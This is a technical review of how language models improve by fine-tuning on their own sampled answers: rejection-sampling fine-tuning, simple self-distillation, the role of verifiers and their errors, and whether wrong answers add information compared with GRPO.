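The sum runs over the correct answers to a question. Each weight w is the answer's probability divided by the total probability of all the correct answers in the group, so the weights add up to 1 and the most probable answer gets the largest. This seems strange at first, because a probable answer already appears more often in the sample and the weight counts its probability a second time. Applied literally, the formula has an extreme effect on long answers. If two correct answers both have an average log-probability of −0.3 per token, but one has 300 tokens and the other has 400, the shorter is e³⁰ times more probable and gets almost all the weight.

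The other two parts keep the model from narrowing too quickly. After every update, the averaged copy moves a thousandth of the way towards the current model, so it trails behind. The loss penalises the current model when its internal representation of a correct answer points in a different direction from the copy's. This penalty replaces the one on changed probabilities that GRPO often includes. The entropy term directly rewards the model for keeping its choices spread out.

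With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, POPO scored 36.67% on AIME 2025 (11 of 30 problems), against 30.00% (9 problems) for GRPO. These scores are pass@8, so they don't measure how reliable a single answer is. The averages over five tests are better evidence, and on those POPO beat GRPO with all six models, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. However, with a 7B model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, POPO was slightly behind on three of the five tests. Xu and Fang suggest that this model had too little entropy left to explore.

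POPO only partly resembles plain SFT. Its first term raises the likelihood of target text, and no answer gets a negative weight. Xu and Fang argue that raising the probability of correct answers lowers that of wrong ones anyway, because probabilities must sum to 1. But the entropy term and the averaged copy use no target text, and the copy is important. On the smallest Qwen model, the full method averaged 37.3% across AIME 2025 and a set of olympiad problems. The average fell to 30.9% without the slow averaging and to 31.7% without the penalty for drifting from the copy. It was 32.9% with equal weights for all correct answers, which is closer to RFT, and 33.3% for GRPO. Xu and Fang didn't include RFT itself in the comparison. Their results suggest that a method can do without explicit penalties for wrong answers if something else keeps the training stable, but they provide little evidence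 about SFT on its own.

### Easy questions, long answers and copied mistakes

Recent reasoning models write pages of working, with checks, restarts and changes of plan, before answering. RFT has trouble with this kind of text, even when the final answer is correct.

Part of the problem is that easy questions contribute more correct answers to the dataset than hard ones. With ten samples each, a question with r = 0.9 supplies about nine correct answers and a question with r = 0.1 supplies about one. *Better, Faster* (Zhong, Ding et al., 2026) measured this on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after first training Qwen models on 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Most of the resulting data came from easy questions, and even the 7B model failed all ten attempts on more than 500 questions.

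A simple way to reduce the imbalance is to cap the number of correct attempts kept per question. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about weather data by writing and running code, keeps at most two, selected by fewest execution errors, then fewest turns, then shortest text. A cap of two would reduce the nine-to-one imbalance to two to one, but it wouldn't help with questions the model never answered correctly.

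When the model fails a question, Zhong and colleagues search its failed attempts, because the model sometimes reaches the right answer partway through long reasoning and then abandons it. Their program looks for a step that states the known correct answer, cuts everything after it, adds a marker that ends the reasoning, and has the model generate a final answer. If that answer is correct, the shortened attempt joins the training data. Like STaR's hints, this method uses the answer key to get training data from a failed question, but the model wrote the reasoning without seeing the key. It also takes much less compute than sampling a whole new attempt. On multiple-choice exams, some of the steps it finds will be lucky guesses, and it can't help with questions where no attempt states the correct answer.

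Zhong and colleagues trained one model on the most repetitive correct answer to each question and found that it wrote more and scored lower than a model trained on randomly chosen correct answers. Training on the shortest correct answer made the model more concise but less accurate, presumably because some questions need the extra work. They therefore select answers for variety between steps rather than brevity. They score each answer by comparing the model's internal representations across it, and the score is low when the steps largely repeat one another. Together with the rescued attempts, this selection raised average performance by up to 10.9 points and reduced the computation needed to produce answers by up to 42.4%.

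The third fault is harder to detect because the verifier checks only the final answer. A correct solution may contain a mistake that the model later corrected, and SFT makes every token of that mistake more probable. *ROSS* (2026) addresses this by training on selected parts of correct solutions. Its data are solutions that a model wrote during an earlier training run and that developers would normally discard. Another model, GLM-5.2, reads each correct solution and marks the passages worth learning. The loss covers only those passages, but the rest stays in the context, so the model learns to correct a mistake without learning to make it.

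The ROSS experiments separate the effect of choosing better answers from the effect of choosing parts of those answers. Each run in the table continues from one of three finished training runs of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Two of those used reinforcement learning, and the third trained the model to match several specialist teachers on its own samples. The figures are average scores on tests of each run's subjects.

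| Further training | Mathematics | Code | Several subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 42.1 | 58.4 |
| More of the original training | 75.4 | 42.3 | 59.2 |
| SFT on all correct answers | 76.0 | 40.8 | 57.7 |
| SFT on the answers GLM-5.2 accepted | 76.3 | 43.0 | 58.5 |
| SFT on the marked parts of those answers | 77.0 | 44.2 | 62.2 |

SFT on all the correct answers, which is ordinary RFT on old samples, made two of the three models worse. Rejecting whole answers with faulty reasoning reversed the loss, and training on the marked parts produced most of the gain in the last column. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the full method raised the score from 64.2% to 68.4%, while SFT on every successful attempt reached 65.2%. Early in the reinforcement learning runs, about 12% of the tokens in the accepted mathematics answers and 23% in the code answers were unwanted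 text outside the marked passages. Over the run, this share fell slightly in mathematics but rose to 28% in code, so reinforcement learning didn't clean up the reasoning by itself.

GLM-5.2 writes none of the training text, but it judges which passages are sound, and that judgement comes from outside the model being trained, so these gains aren't pure self-improvement. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi et al., 2026) uses a critic model in the same way and extends the idea to failed attempts, training on the sound steps and masking the erroneous ones. On SWE-bench Verified, ordinary RFT improved the model by 2.4 points and the masked version by 3.7, to 32.2%.

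Another ROSS experiment used the same marked answers for two SFT runs, one starting from the model after the reinforcement learning run and the other from the model before it. The resulting models scored almost the same in mathematics, 77.0% and 77.1%. The second had none of the reinforcement learning run's parameter updates, yet it beat the model that came straight out of that run (75.2%). SFT on the answers was therefore enough to recover whatever reinforcement learning had achieved on these tests. But the answers came from the reinforcement learning run, and the experiment doesn't show whether repeated RFT would have found equally good ones.

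### How released models use RFT

Developers of released models mostly use RFT to carry over what a model has learned through reinforcement learning. Tencent's *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a technical report on a model for controlling robots, describes using RFT between two reinforcement learning stages. The first stage turns a model with shallow, inconsistent reasoning into a capable one. That model then generates four answers to each question in a large pool, and a filter selects among them. The final answer must satisfy the same reward as in reinforcement learning, a critic model must rate the reasoning as coherent and free of repetition, and the filter favours questions on which the remaining answers agree.

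Tencent's developers use the remaining examples, about a million, to fine-tune the original pre-trained model rather than the model that wrote them. They reason that a model at the end of reinforcement learning has a narrow range of outputs, which further training would preserve. STaR also restarts from the pre-trained model, but for a different reason. The developers run the cycle once, then use the resulting model to start the second reinforcement learning stage, which works on precision. Cost is also a factor, since they regard reinforcement learning as an expensive way to produce reasoning at scale.

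RFT can also merge several models into one. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation model from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou that reasons about a user's interests before suggesting videos, products or live streams. When the developers ran reinforcement learning on all these domains together, the model did worse with reasoning than without it, but reasoning helped when they trained on one domain at a time. They therefore trained a specialist for each domain and then combined them, either by RFT on the specialists' answers or by distillation, in which a single model learns to match the specialists on its own samples. *MintAct* (2026), a report on a model that operates phones, computers and websites, also combines specialists by RFT. Its specialists produced about 90,000 successful attempts, and one epoch of ordinary SFT on them improved the combined model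 in every domain.

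## Fine-tuning on unchecked answers, and what a verifier adds

RFT depends on a verifier to choose which answers to keep. Taken literally, the claim that supervised learning is enough means that a model can improve without a verifier, by fine-tuning on whatever answers it writes. The plainest form of this fails, as one might expect, since the model already produces those answers. But a small change to how the answers are sampled can make it work surprisingly well.

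### Apple's simple self-distillation

The best-known example comes from Apple, where Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, trained six models on their own unchecked programs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect about 10,000 programming contest problems, without solutions.
2. Have the model write one solution to each, with two adjustments to the sampling. The first is temperature, T, which raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A temperature above 1 evens out the choices, and one below 1 favours the most probable token even more. The second is truncation, which removes unlikely tokens. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, T was 1.6, and the computer kept only the 20 most probable tokens, then the smallest group of those whose probabilities reached 0.8.
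3. Throw away empty answers and one-line stubs. Nobody runs the code.
4. Fine-tune the model on the rest with the ordinary SFT loss.

The table shows percentages on LiveCodeBench v6, which has 131 contest problems from early 2025. The "Thinking" models and GPT-OSS-20B are reasoning models.

| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@5 before | Pass@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 | 55.3 | 53.5 | 71.6 |
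| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 | 16.2 | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 | 74.4 | 86.1 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 57.8 | 67.5 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 | 68.2 | 76.7 | 80.2 |

All six models improved, the first by far the most. Its gains were largest on hard problems, where pass@1 rose from 18.3% to 33.6% and pass@5 from 31.1% to 54.1%. For the four Qwen models, pass@5 rose more than pass@1, so training hadn't simply limited them to one way of solving each problem.

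Zhang and colleagues compared many settings on LiveCodeBench v6 itself, which may have inflated the scores slightly. On an older set of 374 problems, Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained 8.5 points, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking and the Llama model each gained only 0.8. The smaller models also lost some skills outside contest programming. Llama's score on AIME 2024 fell from 4.7% to 0.3% because it often answered mathematics questions with a block of code. The two 30B models stayed within about two points of their earlier scores on other tests.

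### Locks and forks

Zhang and colleagues tested whether better sampling settings alone could match the gain from training. They ran the untrained Qwen3-30B-Instruct at many temperatures, and its pass@1 stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. The best of these scores was 11.8 points below the trained model's.

Their explanation relies on two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, such as the value the program needs after "if n ==". At a "fork", several tokens could each begin a good solution, such as a loop or a recursive call at the start of a function. The invented probabilities below show how a temperature of 1.6 and a cut-off of 0.8 affect each kind. Every bad token starts at 0.005.

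| Token | Lock: original | Lock: after temperature | Lock: after truncation | Fork: original | Fork: after temperature | Fork: after truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 0.97 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Second | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Third | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Fourth | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| All others | 0.015 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0 |

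At the lock, the right token alone has a probability above 0.8, so truncation removes everything else. At the fork, it takes all four good tokens to reach 0.8, so truncation keeps all four, and their probabilities are more even than before. SFT then moves the model towards these new probabilities.

The 3% chance of a slip at a lock matters because a program has many locks. With 30 of them, the chance of getting every one right is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. Sampling from the original model at a temperature of 0.5 would nearly eliminate the slips, but it would also raise the probability of the most likely option at the fork from 0.45 to 0.67 and cut that of the fourth option from 0.12 to 0.05. With a single temperature for both, reducing slips at locks also reduces variety at forks.

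Measurements on the real model agree with this account. After training, Qwen3-30B-Instruct put more of its probability on the top few tokens, and raising the temperature at test time brought in more alternatives than before. Forks seem to matter in other kinds of self-distillation too. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) studied a version where the copy of the model that supplies the targets sees extra information about the solution. The trained models used fewer words that mark doubt or a change of direction, such as "but" and "maybe", and did worse when they had room for long answers.

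The explanation is incomplete, though. Sampling from the original model with the training settings already uses the truncated probabilities in the table. A decoder that applied the training settings and then the test settings to the original model could therefore do anything that a model trained to match those probabilities perfectly could do. The sweep covered only decoders that apply temperature and truncation once. Zhang and colleagues argue that training also changes which tokens rank highest, in ways that vary with context, which no fixed decoding rule can do. But a model that matched the truncated probabilities perfectly wouldn't add any new rankings either. If new rankings produce the gain, they must come from the way a neural network generalises from one context to another, which the theory doesn't cover.

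### Where the information comes from

Suppose a model trains on its own samples with no adjustment at all. The average update is

Σ p(answer) ∇log p(answer) = Σ ∇p(answer) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of all possible answers always sum to 1. In reinforcement learning terms, every answer earns a reward of 1, so there is no reason to prefer any of them. The signal in simple self-distillation therefore comes entirely from temperature and truncation. Neither contains any knowledge of programming. Truncation is in effect a bet that improbable tokens are more often mistakes, and the bet pays off because earlier training already put most of the probability on good tokens.

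Zhang and colleagues tested how much the quality of the programs matters by sampling at a temperature of 2 with no truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, and many that began sensibly turned into a jumble of languages. Training on these outputs still raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score from 42.4% to 48.1%. That was the best result from 100 combinations of training length and test temperature, but 62 of the 100 beat the original model.

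Neither the theory nor the idea that the model learns from good programs easily explains this result. Temperatures multiply, so a new model that perfectly fit samples at temperature 2 would behave at 0.9 like the original at 1.8. The original never scored above 43.5% at any temperature in the sweep. Picking the best of 100 runs could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

Earlier reinforcement learning could also have supplied the knowledge that self-distillation brings out. Zhang and colleagues started with released models and don't report how each had been trained. OpenAI has said it used reinforcement learning on GPT-OSS. The Qwen models belong to a family in which smaller models were distilled from larger ones trained with reinforcement learning. Meta describes training Llama 3.1 with SFT, rejection sampling and DPO instead, and that model did improve, but not by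 much.

Better evidence comes from models that have only been through pre-training. *Online SFT for LLM Reasoning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a repeated process in which the current model writes one answer to each of 128 mathematics questions and is then trained on those answers in two updates of 64 each. The sampling temperature was 0.6 for specialised mathematics models and 0.9 for others, but the loss used the model's ordinary probabilities. When sampling and training used the same temperature, the model made no meaningful progress, as the algebra predicts.

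Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own unchecked answers, sampled at temperature 0.6, raised its average pass@1 on six mathematics tests from 12.4% to 36.0%. GRPO, which used a verifier and eight answers per question, reached 33.5%, though it was slightly ahead on pass@8, at 57.7% against 55.6%. These scores overstate what the model learned, because Li and colleagues measured them at temperature 1, where the original model does much worse than at its best settings of 0.6 or below. Much of the gain therefore comes from training the model to behave as if it were sampled at a lower temperature, though they report that the trained model also beat the original at its best temperature. Repeating the process lowers the effective temperature further. Two rounds that each fit the 0.6 samples perfectly would bring it to 0.36, and many more would leave a model that always picks its most probable token.

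Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model that had likewise only been pre-trained. On three of the six tests, it then scored well above the original model's best result at any temperature they tried, so the gains evidently don't require earlier reinforcement learning.

### Confident mistakes

Sharpening can't fix a mistake that the model makes most of the time. Suppose it chooses a wrong approach to a problem with probability 0.7 and a right one with probability 0.3. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 changes these probabilities to 0.80 and 0.20, so training on the samples makes the right approach rarer. A verifier would keep only the solutions that succeed, and if these all used the right approach, that approach would have probability 1 in the training data.

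Zhang and colleagues built a small simulation that includes such a case. At the first step, the most probable token leads to certain failure, and self-distillation raised its probability from 33% to 41%. The overall chance of success still rose from 8.3% to 13.8% at each model's best temperature, because the later locks were safer. Real programs presumably contain both slips and confident mistakes, and the method's value depends on which are more common.

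Fine-tuning on unchecked answers can also make a model worse. *Self-Verified Distillation* trained Qwen3-4B on the model's own unfiltered code, and the trained model scored below the original on both versions of LiveCodeBench. The paper used a temperature of 0.8 and a cut-off of 0.95. These settings remove much less than Apple's did, which may explain the different outcome.

The same model improved when it filtered its own answers. It checked each one for consistency with the question, factual accuracy and correctness, repeated every check, and kept only the answers that passed every time. With this filter, Qwen3-4B gained 8.3 points in programming, 16.7 in mathematics and 11.1 in science. A model's judgement of a finished answer can evidently contain information that its sampling doesn't use. But the same parameters produce both the answers and the judgements, so the two are likely to share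 some mistakes, a problem that an external verifier doesn't have.

### A strict filter and a lenient one

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, measured what a verifier adds by changing only the verifier. The model's task was to write a complete video game for the Godot engine from a one-paragraph brief. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 111 reference projects. The fine-tuned model then wrote eight projects for each training brief, 888 in all.

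The lenient filter opened each project and checked that the engine closed normally. The engine tolerates broken scripts, so 887 projects passed. The strict filter also required the project to launch without errors, and only 73 passed. Zhou and colleagues then retrained Qwen3-14B on the reference projects plus 67 others. The table shows how often the resulting models wrote a game that launched cleanly, on 25 briefs for types of game that weren't in the training data.

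| Added to the 111 reference projects | Clean launches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% |
| 67 duplicates of reference projects | 5.6% |
| 67 projects that passed the lenient filter | 8.6% |
| 67 projects that passed the strict filter | 13.6% |

The lenient filter's projects did no good at all. Of the 67, 54 failed to launch cleanly. By contrast, as few as eight projects from the strict filter raised the rate to 11.3%, and two more rounds with the full strict filter took it to 42.2%. (The reference projects stay in the training data throughout, so this isn't self-improvement in the narrow sense.)

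The lenient run is close to training on unchecked answers, but it shows none of the benefit that Apple's researchers found. However, all the projects that failed the strict filter contained code that the engine couldn't parse. Many of these errors were probably mistakes at locks, which truncation is supposed to remove. A run with the lenient filter and Apple's sampling settings would have been a useful comparison.

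### How a verifier's errors become targets

SFT makes every accepted answer more probable, whether or not the verifier was right to accept it. Suppose a verifier accepts all the correct answers to a question and a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct, called the verifier's precision, is then

precision = r / (r + f(1 − r))

where r is the success rate. A model that fitted the accepted answers perfectly would have this as its new success rate. With no filter, f = 1 and the precision is r, so nothing changes. With f = 0.1, a question with r = 0.5 yields data that are 91% correct, but one with r = 0.1 yields data that are only 53% correct. The same verifier is therefore much less reliable as a source of training data on hard questions, where the model most needs it.

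Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of precision on APPS, a set of programming problems with hidden tests. They started from a Qwen3-4B model that solved 20.4% of 470 held-out problems, and in each run they added 1,300 of its own programs to the training data. Programs that passed all the tests raised the score by 5.2 points, while programs with valid syntax that failed at least one test lowered it by 0.1 points. Programs that passed at least half the tests, but not all, raised it by 2.1 points. The strict filter worked best, but a looser one also helped, presumably because a program that passes most of its tests has a lot right with it.

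In a second experiment, they controlled the share of correct programs directly:

| Share of added programs that were correct | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 |
| 87.5% | 6.3 |
| 75% | 5.4 |
| 50% | 3.6 |
| 25% | 1.9 |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to the share of correct programs. On average, a wrong program added roughly nothing and displaced a correct one that would have helped.

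Sampling more answers didn't make up for a weak filter. Increasing the number of programs per problem from 8 to 32 added 1.6 points with the strict filter, but with the half-the-tests filter the change was too small to distinguish from zero. The strict filter with 8 programs still beat the weaker one with 32.

A verifier can also be perfectly accurate about what it checks and still miss what matters. The launch filter doesn't check whether a game follows its brief. Over three rounds, the clean-launch rate rose almost fivefold, from 8.8% to 42.2%, but the number of projects that both launched and followed the brief, according to a separate judge, rose only from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100. If the two sets of figures are comparable, the share of launching games that followed their brief fell from over half to about a third. A neural network used as the filter would have other blind spots. The benchmark's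 official judge scores games partly on their appearance. Replacing plain coloured rectangles with ready-made artwork raised its art score by 80% with the code unchanged, and even randomly chosen artwork raised it.

Wrong answers do less damage when they aren't the training targets. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) train a model on its own explanations of its attempts, including failed ones. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) suggests that an unchecked expert solution can be useful as context for the copy of the model that supplies the targets, though the wrong solutions tested were probably nearly correct.

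The opposite error, rejecting a correct answer, hurts RFT very little. When Zhou and colleagues hid three-quarters of the correct programs for every problem, the score fell by only 0.03 points, while replacing a quarter of the accepted programs with wrong ones lowered it by 1.6 points. They kept the number of training examples per problem the same, so the result doesn't cover a filter so strict that it leaves some problems with no examples.

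GRPO is more sensitive to this error because it trains on the rejected answers too. Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with GRPO and had the verifier reject a quarter of the correct programs. With an accurate verifier, 49% of the groups had identical marks and gave no training signal. The false rejections reduced this to 14%, since many groups of entirely correct programs now seemed to contain failures. The model received more signal, but much of it made correct programs less likely. By the end, its programs scored 0.61 on an accurate verifier, compared with 0.70 for the model trained without the errors.

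## What plain fine-tuning loses by discarding wrong answers

Discarding rejected answers protects RFT from a verifier's false rejections, but it may also waste information, though how much is disputed. Two short arguments suggest that it wastes none, but GRPO ended well ahead in a carefully controlled experiment.

A training method uses negative feedback when it changes the model based on the information that a particular sampled answer was wrong. We can test for this by replacing one wrong answer with a different wrong answer and checking whether the update changes. RFT discards every wrong answer, as *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) points out, so its update stays the same. The verifier's mark still keeps wrong answers out of the training targets, but their text has no effect. In GRPO, every token of a wrong answer gets a negative advantage, so different mistakes produce different updates.

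### Why reversing the loss is dangerous

The SFT loss adds up −log p over the target answers, and a discarded answer has no term in it. Making the wrong answer a target would only teach the model to repeat it. The natural alternative is to reverse the sign:

loss = −log p(correct answer) + log p(wrong answer)

The first term can't fall below zero, but the second goes to minus infinity as the probability of the wrong answer goes to zero.

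Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *As Simple as Fine-tuning*, explain the resulting failure through logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. A token with logit z has probability e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all tokens. SFT pushes the target token's logit up with a force of 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so the push fades as p approaches 1. Reversing the sign pushes a wrong token's logit down with the same force. That force is 0.5 when the wrong token has a probability of 0.5 and 0.99 when the probability is 0.01, so the push gets stronger as the wrong token becomes less likely. Mao and colleagues conclude that the model eventually collapses.

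Researchers have seen this collapse when using the reversed loss on its own to make models forget chosen texts. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that the model's general usefulness quickly dropped to zero. Each step can move the output by a constant amount, so the damage can grow in proportion to the number of steps.

The reversed loss also shifts probability from a wrong answer to the other answers. Each of the other answers gets a higher logit, raised in proportion to its own current probability. The table shows one step of size 1 against an answer that the model hardly ever gives.

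| Answer | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | +0.60 | 68.3% |
| B | 30% | +0.30 | 25.3% |
| C | 9% | +0.09 | 6.2% |
| D, penalised | 1% | −0.99 | 0.2% |

D could lose only one percentage point, yet A gained more than eight, mostly from B and C. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds that it is worst when the penalised answer is already improbable. If A is also wrong, penalising D has made another wrong answer more likely. *R³L* (2026) describes a related problem in reinforcement learning when most of the sampled answers are wrong. The update then mainly lowers the probability of tokens the model was confident about and only weakly raises that of the alternatives, and the model's answers can lose their structure.

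Sampling from the current model limits how strongly training pushes down wrong answers. A wrong answer with probability p appears in a fraction p of the fresh samples, so the average push on its logit is p(1 − p), which vanishes as p goes to zero. In stored samples, the wrong answer keeps appearing however improbable it has become. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* trained Llama 3 8B on GSM8K with a weight of +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, and accuracy dropped substantially as the samples aged.

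Goldberg's claim therefore holds for the plain SFT loss, and simply reversing that loss is unsafe on a fixed dataset. These limits would matter little if the correct answers provided all the information the wrong ones could.

### Raising correct answers already lowers the others

Since the probabilities of all answers sum to 1, making the correct ones more probable must make the wrong ones less probable overall. The logits show how the loss is shared out. Suppose for simplicity that each complete answer has its own logit. The log-probability of a correct answer c is then z(c) − log Σ e^z, and differentiating it gives

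- 1 − p(c) for the logit of c itself
- −p(j) for the logit of any other answer j

Suppose a model gives the only correct answer to a question a probability of 20%, a common mistake 50% and a rarer one 30%. An SFT step of size 1 on the correct answer changes the logits by +0.8, −0.5 and −0.3, so the probabilities become 46%, 31% and 23%. The common mistake loses the most probability, although no wrong answer appeared in the data. Xu and Fang use the same derivation to argue that Positive-Only Policy Optimization needs no explicit penalties.

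A single step also pushes down any correct answer that the model didn't sample, but this evens out over many fresh samples. The average RFT push is p(1 − r)/r on a correct answer and −p on a wrong one, where p is the answer's probability and r is the success rate. The policy gradient gives p(1 − r) and −pr. For one question, the average RFT update is therefore the policy gradient divided by r, so it pushes down each wrong answer in the same proportion as reinforcement learning does.

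### With unlimited fresh samples, wrong answers add nothing

The same conclusion follows from the way reinforcement learning uses a baseline. As with unchecked answers, the average of ∇log p over the model's own samples is zero. Subtracting a constant b from every reward therefore leaves the average update unchanged:

average of (reward − b) ∇log p = ∇r − b × 0 = ∇r

With b = 0, correct answers have a weight of 1 and wrong answers have a weight of 0. With b = 0.5, the weights are +0.5 and −0.5, and the push away from wrong answers exactly makes up for the reduced weight on correct ones. With b = 1, the model trains only on its wrong answers. The average update is ∇r in all three cases.

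In this idealised setting, training a model on its successes, its failures or both gives the same result. Real training evidently differs greatly from this setting, since Samineni and colleagues' models solved no Countdown problems after training on wrong answers alone.

### What the averages leave out

One difference is noise. Consider an optional step in a solution, such as checking the result, which the model includes in a share f of its answers. RFT compares the step's share among the sampled correct answers with f. GRPO compares its share among correct answers with its share among wrong ones. Let d be the true difference between these last two shares, and let G be the number of answers. If d is small, the strength of the signal relative to the noise (the squared average divided by the variance) is roughly

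- RFT: r(1 − r)² × G × d² / f(1 − f)
- GRPO: r(1 − r) × G × d² / f(1 − f)

RFT therefore needs 1/(1 − r) times as many samples to learn equally reliably whether the step helps. The factor is 1.1 when r = 0.1, 2 when r = 0.5, and 10 when r = 0.9. When most answers are correct, the correct ones look much like the model's average answer, and the few failures are far more informative. By this measure, wrong answers are most useful on questions the model almost always answers correctly.

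The baseline argument also fails for old samples, because ∇log p averages to zero only over samples from the current model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* shows that on samples from another model, subtracting a positive baseline adds a push away from that model's distribution. Including wrong answers from old samples therefore changes the average update as well as its noise. SFT on only the old correct answers stops changing the model once it has matched them, so a developer has to draw new samples sooner than if the wrong answers were used too. In Qin and Springenberg's lever problem, the losing pulls that RFT discards were all on the left lever, so the model could have learned from them to avoid it.

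Both arguments also assume that each answer contributes one small update. In practice, developers often have few correct answers and train on them repeatedly, which makes every part of each answer more probable, including steps that did nothing to produce the right result. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) measured the effects in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. They first fine-tuned a 7B model on solutions from GPT-4 and Gemini, then sampled new solutions from it and ran RFT. Training on the model's own correct solutions helped about as much as doubling the number of problems and solutions from the stronger models. But when they kept the problems fixed and increased the number of correct solutions from 10,000 to 50,000, the gains levelled off, and on GSM8K the error rate eventually rose.

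The researchers suspected that faulty steps in correct solutions caused the problem. To test this, they found steps after which the model usually failed and inserted them into solutions that still reached the right answer. RFT on these solutions produced a worse model than the one that generated them, and the new model often made more such mistakes.

Setlur and colleagues found that wrong answers helped only when training identified the faulty step. Using DPO to train the model to prefer whole correct solutions over whole wrong ones did not improve on the original fine-tuned model. A wrong solution can contain many sound steps, so penalizing all of it wastes much of the information. When they instead cut each wrong solution off at the first step from which the model rarely recovered, the benefit was similar to having eight times as much of the original data.

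A neural network also has no separate logit for each complete answer, so training on a correct answer can make a wrong one more likely. The two may share their first ten lines and differ in one sum. Suppose the shared opening has a probability of 0.2, after which the model gets the sum right 60% of the time. The correct answer then has a probability of 0.12 and the wrong one 0.08. If SFT raises the opening to 0.4 and the chance of getting the sum right to 70%, the correct answer rises to 0.28, but the wrong one rises too, to 0.12. Different answers share the network's parameters, so training on one can raise another even when the wording differs. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) finds a similar problem in preference training, where the gradients of the preferred and rejected answers can overlap heavily. Negative feedback is affected as well, because lowering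 the probability of the wrong solution may also lower that of the sound opening.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, looked for this effect in multiple-choice science questions. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 6,615 questions with their correct answers. This made correct answers to new questions more probable but hardly lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones, and accuracy rose from 60% to 66%. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on wrong answers, using ordinary SFT. Scoring each option by its log-probability under the first copy minus its log-probability under the second raised accuracy to 81%. Increasing the number of wrong examples from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points, while doubling the correct examples added less than one point on average.

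Only part of these gains comes from knowledge of particular mistakes. A second copy trained on irrelevant sentences from another test still brought accuracy to about 70%, perhaps because subtracting its score cancels a general preference for certain wordings. Also, the people who wrote the test, not the model, wrote the wrong answers, and the pair of copies can't easily generate answers. The experiment shows that SFT on correct answers can do almost nothing to correct plausible mistakes, but it doesn't show how much a self-improvement loop would gain from correcting them.

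### An experiment in which a program checks every step

In most reasoning tasks, nobody can be certain which steps of a long answer are valid. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoids this problem by using an invented task whose rules are all known. The task uses a grammar of 20 letters, each of which can expand into one or more short strings. If b expands to dff, for instance, then dff can contract back to b. No two rules share a string, so each string can come from only one letter.

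A small transformer was first trained from scratch on long chains of random, valid expansions and contractions, none of which included a shortcut that combined several rules. In the second stage, the model received a long word and had to contract it to a single target letter within 256 tokens. At difficulty 1, the solution fits within the limit if the model applies one rule at a time. Each further level needs one more step than the limit allows, so the model has to find a shorter route. Training used levels 1 to 3, and the tests went up to level 5.

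Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with RFT on the same supply of problems. Both methods drew four answers to each problem from the current model, so the RFT was online. The reward was 1 if the output had the right format and ended in the target letter, and 0 otherwise. It didn't depend on whether the individual rewrites were valid. Both methods used the same batch size and the same penalty for moving away from the original model. The team tuned the two methods separately and ran each three times.

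RFT improved faster at first, especially on easier problems, and then levelled off. GRPO started more slowly but kept improving and overtook it, with the largest lead on the hardest problems. (Xiong and colleagues saw a similar crossover in mathematics.) The original model had little chance of solving these problems by luck. Even with 1,024 attempts each, it solved 17.5% of 80 test problems:

| Difficulty | Original model's pass@1024 |
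|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 18.75% |
| 3 | 6.25% |
| 4 | 0% |
| 5 | 0% |

After GRPO, the model solved problems at levels 4 and 5 with only 16 attempts.

A program then sorted every rewrite in the successful answers. A "macro" combines several successive contractions into one step. For example, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, the model can go straight from bae to a. A "parallel" rewrite performs independent contractions together. Both are valid shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues call any other departure from the basic rules spurious.

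At first, GRPO mostly improved the model's use of the basic rules. Macros became more common after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered basic contractions by about 12,500, while parallel rewrites increased more slowly. By the end, most macros in the model's answers had appeared at earlier checkpoints. The model trained with RFT found fewer valid shortcuts and reused them less. It also produced many more spurious rewrites, which remained a large share of its shortcuts throughout training.

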